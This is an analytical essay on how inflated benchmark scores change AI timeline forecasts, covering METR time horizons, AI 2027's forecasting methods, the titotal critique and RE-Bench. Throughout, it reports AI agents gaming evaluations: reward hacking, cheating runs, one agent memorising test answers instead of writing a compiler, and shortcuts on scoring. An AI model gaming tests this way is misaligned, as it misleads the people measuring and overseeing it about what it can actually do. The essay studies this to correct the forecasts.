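The last column is an upper limit for a two-year trend, because any inflation already present at the start leaves less room for it to grow. Even so, most of the possible delay comes from the trend, and there is less evidence on how inflation has changed over time than on its present size.

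The correction can also bring the date forward. If k fell from 2.4 to 1.5 over the past year, perhaps because newer models cheat less, the true horizon grew faster than the measured one. Extending that faster growth gives a date about four months earlier than the undiscounted forecast, even after the level discount. This case is relevant to any forecaster who cites the low cheating rates of late 2026 as a reason for a small k.

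### When the threshold cancels the discount

The formula for T depends only on the ratio H/h, so if the threshold H is in the same inflated units as the horizon h, dividing both by k does not change T.

Constant inflation in measured horizons cancels out when a forecaster bases the threshold on experience with those horizons. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on their speed from −20% to +20%. Suppose a forecaster starts from those results and judges that full automation needs a horizon 1,000 times as long as the one measured at the time. The inflation then raises the measured horizon and the threshold by the same factor.

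The full discount k applies when the forecaster bases the threshold on human work, for instance by reasoning that the AI must handle projects that take a person a month. This is because a month of human work is the same length however much the models cheat. The working day, week, month and year in *The Customer Is the Builder* are thresholds of this kind.

Lifland's ten-year threshold already includes a twentyfold allowance for the difference between METR's tasks and real work, which adds about 16 months of delay at a doubling time of 3.6 months. A further discount k for shortcuts is justified only if Lifland did not mean the allowance to cover them too, so a forecaster who borrows a threshold has to find out what it already allows for.

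Growth in inflation cancels in this way only if the forecaster set the threshold using the inflation expected on the forecast date, which seems rare. If the threshold allows only for today's inflation and inflation keeps doubling every year, the measured horizon will reach the threshold while the true horizon is still far short of it. In the example, the whole 15-month trend delay remains.

Lewis's more general complaint is that the threshold, which links the measurement to anything people care about, usually lies far outside the data, where nobody can check it yet. According to Lewis, the AI Futures Project has been willing to extrapolate 80% horizons to thresholds between about 3 and 125 years. At 3.6 months per doubling, moving from the lowest of those thresholds to the highest delays the forecast by about 19 months, far more than any level discount in the table.

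### Whether q is the same at every length

The formulas assume that a model's passes on ten-minute tasks are as likely to be valid as its passes on ten-hour tasks, which is probably wrong. When METR (2026) excluded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, several long tasks had no runs left, so the detected cheating was at least partly concentrated on the tasks that matter most for the horizon.

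*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a related gap directly by giving AI agents 30 programming projects, from a text parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that checked the same features in combination, as real use would. Every leading agent passed nearly all of the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap in pass rates widened with project size, and in the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced a 2,900-line table of memorized answers to the tests.

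These numbers can't be converted directly into values of q. Zhao and colleagues count every gap as reward hacking, including cases where an agent tried to build each feature properly but failed to make them work together. Project size also explains only about a fifth of the variation. But the direction of the relationship is what one would expect, since a longer task has more places to take a shortcut.

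The discount to the 50% horizon should use the value of q for tasks near that length. Suppose that Opus 4.6 had no false passes on tasks under an hour, that a fifth of its passes on longer tasks were false, and that two thirds of all its passes were on the short tasks. The average q would be about 0.93, and the formula would give a horizon of a little over nine hours. With the q of 0.8 for the longer tasks, it would give about five hours. An average cheating rate for a whole benchmark can therefore understate the discount considerably.

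If q falls with task length, a level discount also becomes a trend discount, because each new generation of models has its horizon among longer tasks, which are easier to game. If k rises by 10% with every doubling of the measured horizon, the true horizon gains only about 0.86 doublings each time, and ten true doublings take nearly 42 months instead of 36. But Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models, so q at any given length may rise as models improve. How far these two effects offset each other in METR's suite is unknown.

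The valid share, q, probably also varies sharply from task to task. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. A loophole that works in one run therefore probably works in most of the others. Few tasks are near the current horizon, so q there may depend on whether two or three of them have loopholes in their scoring.

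### Whether every doubling is the same step

Counting doublings also assumes that going from 12 to 24 hours is about as hard as going from three to six years. METR builds this assumption into its curve by making difficulty rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, the same for all the models, whose steepness could vary but which could never fall.

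The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of that gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The curve and the line are nearly the same for the strongest models.

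So the conversion from q to k is reasonable for Opus 4.6, whose horizon lies on the straight part of the curve both before and after the discount. It is unreliable for a model with a ten-minute horizon, which lies on the flat part, where success hardly changes with task length and a few false passes could move the horizon by a large factor. This makes it hard to estimate a trend discount by comparing inflation in today's models with inflation in the models of 2023 and 2024.

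Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their method also estimates each model's ability without using human time, and once rescaled, these estimates match METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Each doubling of METR's horizon has so far meant a roughly equal gain in ability, even on the part of the chart where the horizon was a poor measure of task length.

METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues past that point. In the example, the last nine of the ten doublings lie beyond it. If difficulty were flat between a working month and a working year, models would pass through that range almost at once, which would remove up to 13 of the 36 months. If difficulty rose more steeply there than the straight line implies, the forecast would lengthen.

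This problem affects the delay from a level discount much less. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal the AI's ability minus a multiple of the task's difficulty. If only a share q of passes is valid, the AI needs extra log-odds of −ln(2q − 1) to pass validly half the time, however long the task is. For q = 0.9 that is about 0.22. In the example, ability rises by about 0.11 a month, so the delay is about two months, which matches the level formula. The delay stays the same wherever the threshold lies and whatever the curve does beyond 30 hours, as long as ability rises steadily and q at the threshold is still 0.9.

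## Forecasts that extend the time-horizon trend

The simplest forecasts extend METR's trend at a constant doubling time. AI 2027's first method, which Lifland and Jurkovic call time-horizon extension, lets the doubling time shrink or grow. In both methods, discounting the latest horizon usually moves the forecast date less than a plausible change in the doubling time does.

### How the measured doubling time has moved

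METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, its estimate using version 1.1 of its task suite was a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports that the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues puts it at about 3.6 months.

These figures cover different periods, so the steady acceleration they appear to show may not be real. METR's January data show how much the period matters. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

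| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Ten doublings at the version 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days | 65 months |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 43 months |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 29 months |

METR did not re-test the models from before 2023, so the first row combines their old scores with the new ones. Even within the original suite, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 nearly halves the doubling time. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the version 1.1 doubling time since 2023 but longer than the one since 2024, so it doesn't show whether growth sped up during 2026. It also covers only tasks that a program can check, not the tests of judgment in the same update.

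A forecaster has to decide which of these rates will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the version 1.1 results, puts recent growth at about ten times a year, compared with 3.3 times under METR's old estimate, and predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error against a score. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly only while it was a small part of their computing budgets. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for one more year and every seven months after that, ten doublings would take about 59 months instead of 36, a delay of 23 months. The middle discount (k = 1.5) gives a delay of about two months.

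### Same models, different tasks

Part of the shift in the doubling time came from changes to the tasks. When METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on version 1.1, the time horizons of older models mostly fell and those of newer models rose. The horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and that of an earlier version fell by 35%. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320.

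On the original suite, the time horizon of Opus 4.5 was 34 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4, released about two years earlier. On version 1.1, the same two models differed by a factor of 89, which shortened the implied doubling time from about 4.8 months to 3.8. Across all the models since 2023, the change of suite shortens a ten-doubling forecast by 11 months.

METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a smaller part to its new test software. The software could still matter for a single model. When METR ran the original tasks in it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it has no strict rule for choosing them.

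The revision also provides a weak test for benchmark inflation, because some of the tasks that METR removed or rewrote had been easy to exploit. If exploits had inflated the newest models' horizons, fixing those tasks should have shortened the horizons and flattened the trend. Instead, the horizons rose and the trend got steeper. The test is weak because METR added 73 tasks at the same time, which could have hidden a fall.

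### Three dates from one model

METR calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: 270 hours if cheating counts as success, 71 hours if the cheating runs are left out, and 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure. At 3.6 months per doubling, a forecast that starts from 270 hours reaches a given threshold about 16 months earlier than one that starts from 11.3 hours, and a forecast that starts from 71 hours reaches it about 10 months earlier. For a threshold of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the wait is about 10 months from 270 hours and 27 months from 11.3 hours.

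Later measurements support the lowest figure, 11.3 hours. Faisal's account of the November update puts GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, at about 40 hours, or one working week. That would be a large step backward if GPT-5.6 Sol had really been at 71 or 270 hours in June. Starting from 11.3 hours, five months of growth at the measured rate gives about 30 hours, which is close to 40 given the size of the errors. However, the June and November figures come from different suites, and the change to version 1.1 alone changed GPT-5's estimate by 55%.

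### The inputs of AI 2027's first method

Lifland and Jurkovic start from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025. They give most inputs as a median and an 80% interval, and the simulation draws a value for each input on every run.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
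| Horizon required for a superhuman coder | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 working years) |
| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Chance of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% |
| Chance of subexponential growth | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

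In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the subexponential case, 10% more. The simulation also shortens the timeline to account for AI systems speeding up AI research along the way. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic both had a median date of 2027, with 80% intervals of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

The starting horizon is a point estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon. The gap was larger for Opus 4.6, so Sonnet's success curve is steeper and the same valid share implies a smaller discount. With a valid share of q = 0.9, Sonnet's 80% horizon falls from 15 minutes to about 7.5, so k is about 2 and the discount adds about one doubling.

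How long that doubling takes depends on the kind of growth. Jurkovic's threshold is 1,000 times the starting horizon, or ten doublings, and Lifland's is 80,000 times, or a little over 16 doublings. The table uses the median inputs and leaves out the last two adjustments and the research speed-up.

| Growth | Jurkovic's threshold | Delay from k = 2 | Lifland's threshold | Delay from k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
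| Exponential | 45 months | 4.5 months | 73 months | 4.5 months |
| Superexponential | 29 months | 1.6 months | 37 months | 0.8 months |
| Subexponential | 71 months | 12 months | 168 months | 21 months |

The research speed-up would shorten all of these delays, because the added doubling comes at the end, when AI is supposed to help most. The large delays in the last row apply to a case that both forecasters thought only 10% likely.

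Inflated scores could also have affected this forecast through the doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic arrived at 4.5 months by weighing METR's seven-month trend, its 3.5-month trend since 2024, and a 2.5-month trend on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench trend is the most exposed to contamination because the solutions to its tasks are public. Lifland and Jurkovic don't give exact weights, but the geometric mean of the two METR figures alone is about 4.9 months. Using that instead of 4.5 would add four to seven months to the forecast in the exponential case, about as much as halving the starting horizon.

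The threshold is a much larger source of uncertainty. Lifland's interval for it runs from one month to 1,200 years, a range of nearly 14 doublings, or 62 months of exponential growth. Lifland's median includes a twentyfold allowance for the gap between benchmarks and real work, which can be roughly checked against more recent data. Naam converted an index of benchmark results into METR-style 80% horizons and found them 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios are right, Lifland's allowance was too small by a factor of 1.6 to 2, and correcting it would add three to five months to the forecast.

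### How superexponential growth absorbs a discount

Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction s less time than the one before. The second then takes D(1 − s) months, the third D(1 − s)², and so on. The sum of n such terms is

T = D × (1 − (1 − s)^n) / s

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months (D = 3.6) and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (s = 0.1), ten doublings take about 23 months, compared with 36 under exponential growth, and the tenth takes only 1.4 months. An eightfold level discount adds three more doublings at the end, where they are shortest, so it adds about 3.4 months instead of 10.8. The middle discount, k = 1.5, adds about three weeks instead of two months.

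By contrast, a trend discount delays the forecast by the same proportion whatever the value of s, because D multiplies the whole formula. If the doubling time is 30% too short, so is the forecast. In the case where inflation doubles every year, the true doubling time is 5.1 months, and the ten doublings take about 33 months instead of 23. This delay is shorter than the 15 months under exponential growth, but the same proportion of the forecast.

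As n grows, (1 − s)^n shrinks toward zero and T approaches D/s, so the horizon also becomes infinite after a finite time. For D = 3.6 and s = 0.1, that time is 36 months. The first ten doublings take about 23 months, so a level discount of any size can add at most about 13 months.

### The dispute over the 10% step

The best-known criticism of the method, published in June 2025 by the blogger and computational physicist titotal in a critique of AI 2027's timeline models, is based on this property. With the median inputs, D/s is 45 months, so the superexponential curve reaches infinity in late 2028 regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold. On this view, the assumption of superexponential growth determines the date, and METR's data on AI capabilities in 2025 hardly matter. titotal also objected that many curves grow faster than an exponential, and that the forecasters had given no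 good reason for choosing this one or for a step of exactly 10%.

A Reddit user tested the point by running the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. Both results follow from the formula, because the 60-billion-fold cut adds nearly 36 doublings. For Jurkovic's threshold, these take about 15 months in the superexponential case and more than 13 years in the exponential one. The test therefore counts against the superexponential runs, which made up 40 to 45% of the simulation, but the forecast as a whole did respond to its starting point.

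The authors replied at length in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They conceded that their thinking on superexponential growth had been underdeveloped when they published, and that one supporting argument, in a footnote, was wrong. But they concluded that they should have given it more than 45%. Their reasons are mostly conceptual:

- METR defines a task's length by how long people take, so an AI that outperforms people at every length has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.
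- Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks draws mainly on general skills such as planning over long periods. These skills carry over from one long task to another more than the skills for short tasks do, so progress should speed up at long horizons.

The argument from infinite horizons is hard to dispute if one accepts that definition of length, but it doesn't establish when the speed-up begins. Horizons could grow at a steady rate until they reach ten years and accelerate only afterward, when the forecast no longer depends on them. Neither argument justifies the 10% step. With Lifland's threshold, a step of 5% gives 51 months and a step of 15% gives 28, so this guess moves the date by almost two years. Lifland later used a range for the step instead of a fixed value.

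Code fixes changed the forecast most. titotal had found a bug in how the simulation handled research speed-ups, and fixing it moved the median by nine months. Fixing all the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller changes, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The 27-month shift in the median is far larger than any delay in the exponential or superexponential rows of the table above.

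### Whether inflation could look like acceleration

Growing score inflation could explain some of the faster doubling of time horizons since 2024, but probably less than half of it. Lifland and Jurkovic cited this faster doubling as evidence for superexponential growth.

At seven months per doubling, the horizon doubles 1.7 times a year, and at 3.6 months it doubles 3.3 times. For inflation to account for the whole difference, k would have to triple every year and would be above 9 after two years. For a model with Opus 4.6's success curve, more than a third of the recorded passes would then have to be false even after METR's review. Nothing in the evidence on cheating or contamination suggests a rate that high. If k had risen from 1 to 2.4 over two years, as in the high discount, inflation would explain about 40% of the speed-up, and the true doubling time would be about 4.4 months. Under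 the middle discount, inflation would explain about 18%.

Several explanations other than inflated scores could account for the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that companies have targeted these fields, and that tasks whose answers a program can check are natural targets for reinforcement learning. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that recent training has not focused on, though there was too little early data to be sure. Inflated scores would fit this pattern too, because the automatic checks that make tasks useful for training are also what models exploit when they take shortcuts.

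AI's own contribution to research could also explain some of the speed-up. Newsroom America mentions a November 2026 METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That can't account for the faster trend METR had already measured by early 2025, when Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster.

Release dates can also make progress appear to accelerate more than it has. METR dates each model by its public release, and companies seem to have shortened the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after its main training run, and Grok 3 about one month after. As the delay shrinks, releases get closer together and the trend looks steeper than the underlying progress.

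A discount could also change which growth curve seems to fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about one hour in early 2025, and by November 2026 the best models had reached about 40 hours, which is 5.3 doublings in about 20 months. The superexponential curve with the AI 2027 medians predicts 5.6 doublings, and an exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time predicts 4.4, so the recorded growth is closer to the superexponential curve. Dividing only the latest horizon by 1.5 leaves 4.7 doublings, and dividing it by 2.4 leaves 4.1, both of which are closer to the exponential.

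This is probably the most important way a modest discount affects the forecast, since the two curves give dates 16 months apart for Jurkovic's threshold and three years apart for Lifland's. But the comparison is weak evidence. Even the undiscounted figures don't show that growth is superexponential, because a steady doubling time of 3.6 months also predicts 5.6 doublings. An error of a factor of two in either horizon, which is normal for METR's estimates, also changes the count by one doubling.

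### The discount beside ordinary statistical error

For version 1.1 and models since 2023, the confidence interval on the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so ten doublings would take anywhere from 35 to 53 months. METR calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs, and it does not cover uncertainty about whether the trend will continue.

The choice of curve matters about as much as the middle discount. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours under METR's standard method and eight or nine hours under the alternatives described earlier, a difference of about two months' growth at the current rate. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve moves some horizons for the GPT-4 generation outside METR's published 95% intervals, which could affect a trend that begins in 2023.

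Noise in the task lengths is another source of error. METR uses only the successful human attempts to set a task's length, so a task that several people failed can look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. That would bring a forecast with a fixed threshold forward by one to two months, nearly offsetting the middle discount. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

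The same reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which is reassuring about the trend. But a 10% change in the doubling time still moves a 36-month forecast by 3.6 months, more than the middle discount adds. Showing that the trend is robust to the treatment of human times also doesn't show that it is robust to inflated scores, because ErnestScribbler changed the task lengths but not the record of which tasks the models passed.

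Unlike these errors, undetected cheating and contamination bias the forecast in only one direction, so a forecaster should adjust the central date for them even when the shift is small compared with the interval. How much the adjustment changes the odds depends on the other uncertainties in the forecast. If the doubling time for models since 2023 were the only uncertain input, the middle discount would lower the chance of reaching a threshold ten doublings away by the original median date from 50% to about 30%. In AI 2027's first method, with exponential growth and Lifland's threshold, halving the starting horizon lowers the corresponding chance only to about 43%, because the threshold could be anywhere from a month to 1,200 years, which already spreads the possible dates over many years.

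## Forecasts that start from RE-Bench scores

In AI 2027's second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, the forecasters first estimate when AI systems will score close to the maximum on RE-Bench. They then list the gaps that would remain between such a system and a superhuman coder, and add months for each one. Lifland gave this method significantly more weight than time-horizon extension because it addresses the gaps between tests and real work one by one instead of covering them all with a high threshold. Discounting RE-Bench scores by 20% delays the first step by roughly four to twelve months, while the forecasters' estimates for the later steps differ by years.

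### What RE-Bench measures and where scores stand

Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench in 2024 to measure how far AI could automate AI research. Each of its seven tasks comes with working code, whose performance the contestant tries to improve as much as possible. One task is to speed up a program that runs on a graphics chip, and another is to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that METR rescales the raw measures because they differ from task to task. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and 1 matches a standard set by human experts. The benchmark score is the average over the tasks, and it can exceed 1.

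At the end of 2024 the best AI score on RE-Bench was 0.61, close to the 0.66 that the median person reaches in eight hours. A year later it was 1.13, which Gemini 3 Pro achieved on five of the seven tasks. The median guess among the 421 people who answered a forecasting survey was 1.1. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who work for the group behind AI 2027, expected faster progress than that, and they did worst on the RE-Bench question, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

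METR's time-horizon data also include the share of runs that pass, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page tabulates from METR's public logs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 3% of its runs, Opus 4.5 passed 62% and Opus 4.6 passed 97%. The share fell across OpenAI's models, from 38% for GPT-5 to 35% for GPT-5.2 and 25% for GPT-5.3-Codex, so a trend in the best score can mostly reflect one developer's models.

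METR's pass mark is an average human score, well below the 1.5 that Lifland and Jurkovic require, so Opus 4.6 could pass 97% of the time without having reached the top of the benchmark. But the best models' time horizons have more than tripled since Opus 4.6, so the leading models of late 2026 have probably reached 1.5 or come close.

Gemini 3 Pro's results depend heavily on the kind of score. The model set the record of 1.13 but passed only 35% of METR's runs. Google runs RE-Bench as a safety test, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) put the model's overall score "substantially below" the level that would trigger an alert.

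### Why RE-Bench scores are easy to inflate

RE-Bench's instructions and solutions are online, so contamination is a risk. Opus 4.6's results dropped 40% on private tasks, though METR thought the scores behind that drop were probably legitimate.

Lifland and Jurkovic use only five RE-Bench tasks, so a shortcut on one can supply a fifth of the total score, or more if the task has a high maximum. Epoch AI's estimated maximum scores for the seven RE-Bench tasks range from 1.25 to 2.53, and three are below 1.5. A model can therefore average 1.5 across the seven only by scoring above that on some of the others, and the two tasks with maxima of about 2.5 allow the highest scores.

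Contestants can also check their score while they work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed estimates to AI 2027, noted that AI agents in the original study ran the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' performance came from small adjustments to the starting settings. The rules allow this, but it rewards trial and error that is seldom possible in real research, which rarely has a program that can immediately score an idea.

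Lifland and Jurkovic also accept best-of-K scores, for which a model attempts a task K times and keeps the attempt with the highest score. They argue that this is fair because the human contestants could see their scores too. However, it also selects lucky runs and successful shortcuts. If a model cheats in 5% of its runs and a cheating run always scores highest, the best of ten runs has about a 40% chance of being a cheating run. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped the task on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated. They also dropped the Scaling Law Experiment, because models could succeed at it by luck under best-of-K. That experiment is also one of the two tasks on which Google reported the largest gains for Gemini 3 Pro.

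### From scores to a saturation date

Lifland and Jurkovic count RE-Bench as saturated when a model scores 1.5 for no more than a person would be paid to do the same work. They chose 1.5 because METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores average about 1.67, and they wanted a level that a model could certainly reach. A score of 1.5 beats about 95% of human attempts and is roughly what they think the best person would average.

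They then fit a logistic curve to the record scores over time. The curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling L:

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here r is the growth rate and m is the date at which the score reaches half of the ceiling, L. The ceiling is unknown, so the forecast draws it at random from a bell curve centered on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The fitted curve reaches 1.5 sometime in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 changes that date by about half a year.

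Instead of this date, the simulation uses a range that each forecaster gave an 80% chance of containing the saturation date. Jurkovic chose August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch chose September 2025 to January 2031. They expected the curve to be slightly too fast because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

### The seven gaps

A system that has saturated RE-Bench can do well-defined research engineering tasks about a day long. The forecasters describe a series of milestones between that system and a superhuman coder, each adding a requirement to the previous ones. The table gives their median estimates of the time between milestones, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

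| Gap | What the AI must now handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take a person weeks, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | A vague description and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
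| Specialization | The exact projects AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as human engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation converts these into fewer calendar months, because it assumes that AI speeds up research along the way. At saturation, algorithms improve 5 to 60% faster than in 2024. By the time a superhuman coder arrives, they improve 8.5 times as fast in Lifland's median estimate. The other half of progress comes from computing power, which doesn't speed up. With Lifland's medians, the original formula reduces the 42.5 months to about 22 calendar months. Lifland's median saturation date was around the start of 2027, so this gives a superhuman coder in late 2028. In the full simulation, the median arrival date was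 December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

### A 20% discount worked through

Suppose that RE-Bench scores are 20% too high, about the gain from a shortcut that supplied a model's entire score on one of five equal tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic give a score of about 0.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Assume also that the ceiling is 2.0 and that the curve reaches 1.5 in August 2026, consistent with their "sometime in 2026".

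On a logistic curve, ln(S/(L − S)) rises in a straight line over time. It is −0.85 at a score of 0.6 and 1.10 at a score of 1.5, so it rises by 1.95 in 18 months, or 0.108 a month. Extending the line backward gives a score of about 0.21 in February 2024, and extending it forward gives about 1.13 in December 2025, which matches the actual best score.

The discount lowers 0.6 to 0.48. If the earlier score of 0.21 needs the same 20% discount, the line through the two corrected points reaches 1.5 about four months later than the line through the original points. If only the newest score was inflated, the corrected line is also flatter, which makes the delay about nine months. The second row of the table repeats the calculation with the scores of 0.6 in February 2025 and 1.13 in December 2025.

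| Latest score | Saturation without a discount | Delay if both scores were inflated | Delay if only the latest was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (February 2025) | August 2026 | 4 months | 9 months |
| 1.13 (December 2025) | August 2026 | 6 months | 12 months |

The delays are longer in the second row because a 20% cut moves a score further on the logistic scale when the score is closer to the ceiling. The delays also depend on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1.82, the average of the seven maxima that Epoch AI lists, the undiscounted date in the first row would be about two months later.

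Delays of four and nine months are about a tenth and a fifth of Lifland's 42.5 months of gaps. In calendar time, they are about a fifth and two fifths. The gaps take only about 22 calendar months, while the delays last nearly their full length because the assumed speed-up is small before saturation.

A forecaster could also keep the saturation date and lower the estimate of what a saturated system can do. Lifland guessed that such a system would complete 60% of tasks that take the best people eight hours, and that its 80% horizon would be about 2.5 hours. If a fifth of its successes were false, its true success rate would be 48%. METR found that the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and at that ratio the system's 80% horizon would be shorter by a factor of about 1.8. At Lifland's median doubling time of three months, this adds a little over 2 months to the first gap, or about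 1 calendar month after the speed-ups. If the saturated system also sped up research no more than the AI of 2024 did, the forecast date would move another month or two later.

A forecaster can account for inflated scores by moving the saturation date later or by widening the first gap, but doing both would count the inflation twice. If saturation means a true score of 1.5, it arrives later, but the system has the abilities that Lifland and Jurkovic described. If saturation means a recorded score of 1.5, it arrives on schedule, but the system is weaker and the first gap is wider.

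### Estimates that a score discount does not reach

The six gaps after the first make up 24.5 of Lifland's 42.5 months, and most of them are judgments. The estimate for engineering complexity is typical. Lifland estimated that moving from the first milestone to very large codebases was like a fourfold increase in lines of code, or two doublings, which would take six months at three months each. Lifland then halved this to three months because lines of code would grow faster if nothing else about the tasks got harder. FutureSearch estimated 11 months for the same step, partly because a system might have to understand a million lines to make the right change. Correcting RE-Bench scores would not settle this disagreement.

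Two of the later gaps have some connection to benchmarks. For feedback loops, Jurkovic started from the effect of best-of-K on RE-Bench, which seemed to be worth four to eight months of progress. Jurkovic guessed that this covered a third of the problem, which gave 12 to 24 months, and then assumed that earlier milestones would have closed half of that, which left 6 to 12. Jurkovic's final median was only three months, partly because training on tasks that are easy to check might carry over to tasks that aren't. This gap is probably wider if shortcuts contribute more to best-of-K scores than Jurkovic assumed.

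The cost-and-speed gap depends on how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. Forecasters measure this by finding a cheaper model that matches an older one's benchmark scores, as Jurkovic did with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. If the cheaper model's scores are more inflated than the older one's, the price of real ability has fallen more slowly than the comparison suggests. But Lifland's estimate allowed for prices falling between 10-fold and 10,000-fold a year, so a modest correction would be small compared with the other uncertainties.

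Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's sums of the gaps differ by 42 months, several times the delay from a 20% discount. Changes to the simulation also had a larger effect than the discount. In May 2025 Lifland revised it, mainly to account better for diminishing returns in software research, and the median for this method moved from December 2028 to March 2030. According to *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), removing the research speed-ups entirely from the original version would have made Lifland's median four years later.

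### The dispute over the fit

titotal's critique also disputed whether RE-Bench scores belonged in the forecast. When titotal fitted the ceiling along with the rest of the curve, the best fit had RE-Bench already near its maximum. titotal didn't believe this result, but used it to show that the data could not identify a ceiling until scores had clearly begun to level off. The ceiling of 2.0 was therefore an assumption. Testing values from 1.75 to 2.25 did not show that it was harmless, because a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach 1.5.

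Lifland replied in the comments that it made no sense to give weight to a fit with a maximum of 0.5 when reference solutions were known to score 1.0. He argued that setting the maximum by judgment was better than having no fit. The score of 1.13 at the end of 2025 supports him on this point.

titotal's complaint that the forecasters had ignored their own curve was harder to answer. The most likely saturation date in Jurkovic's range was in mid to late 2025, outside the curve's 80% interval of early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland defended adjusting a fit by judgment but agreed that they should have explained it more clearly. For anyone applying a discount, this means that correcting the scores and refitting the curve changes nothing in the simulation unless the forecaster also changes the range.

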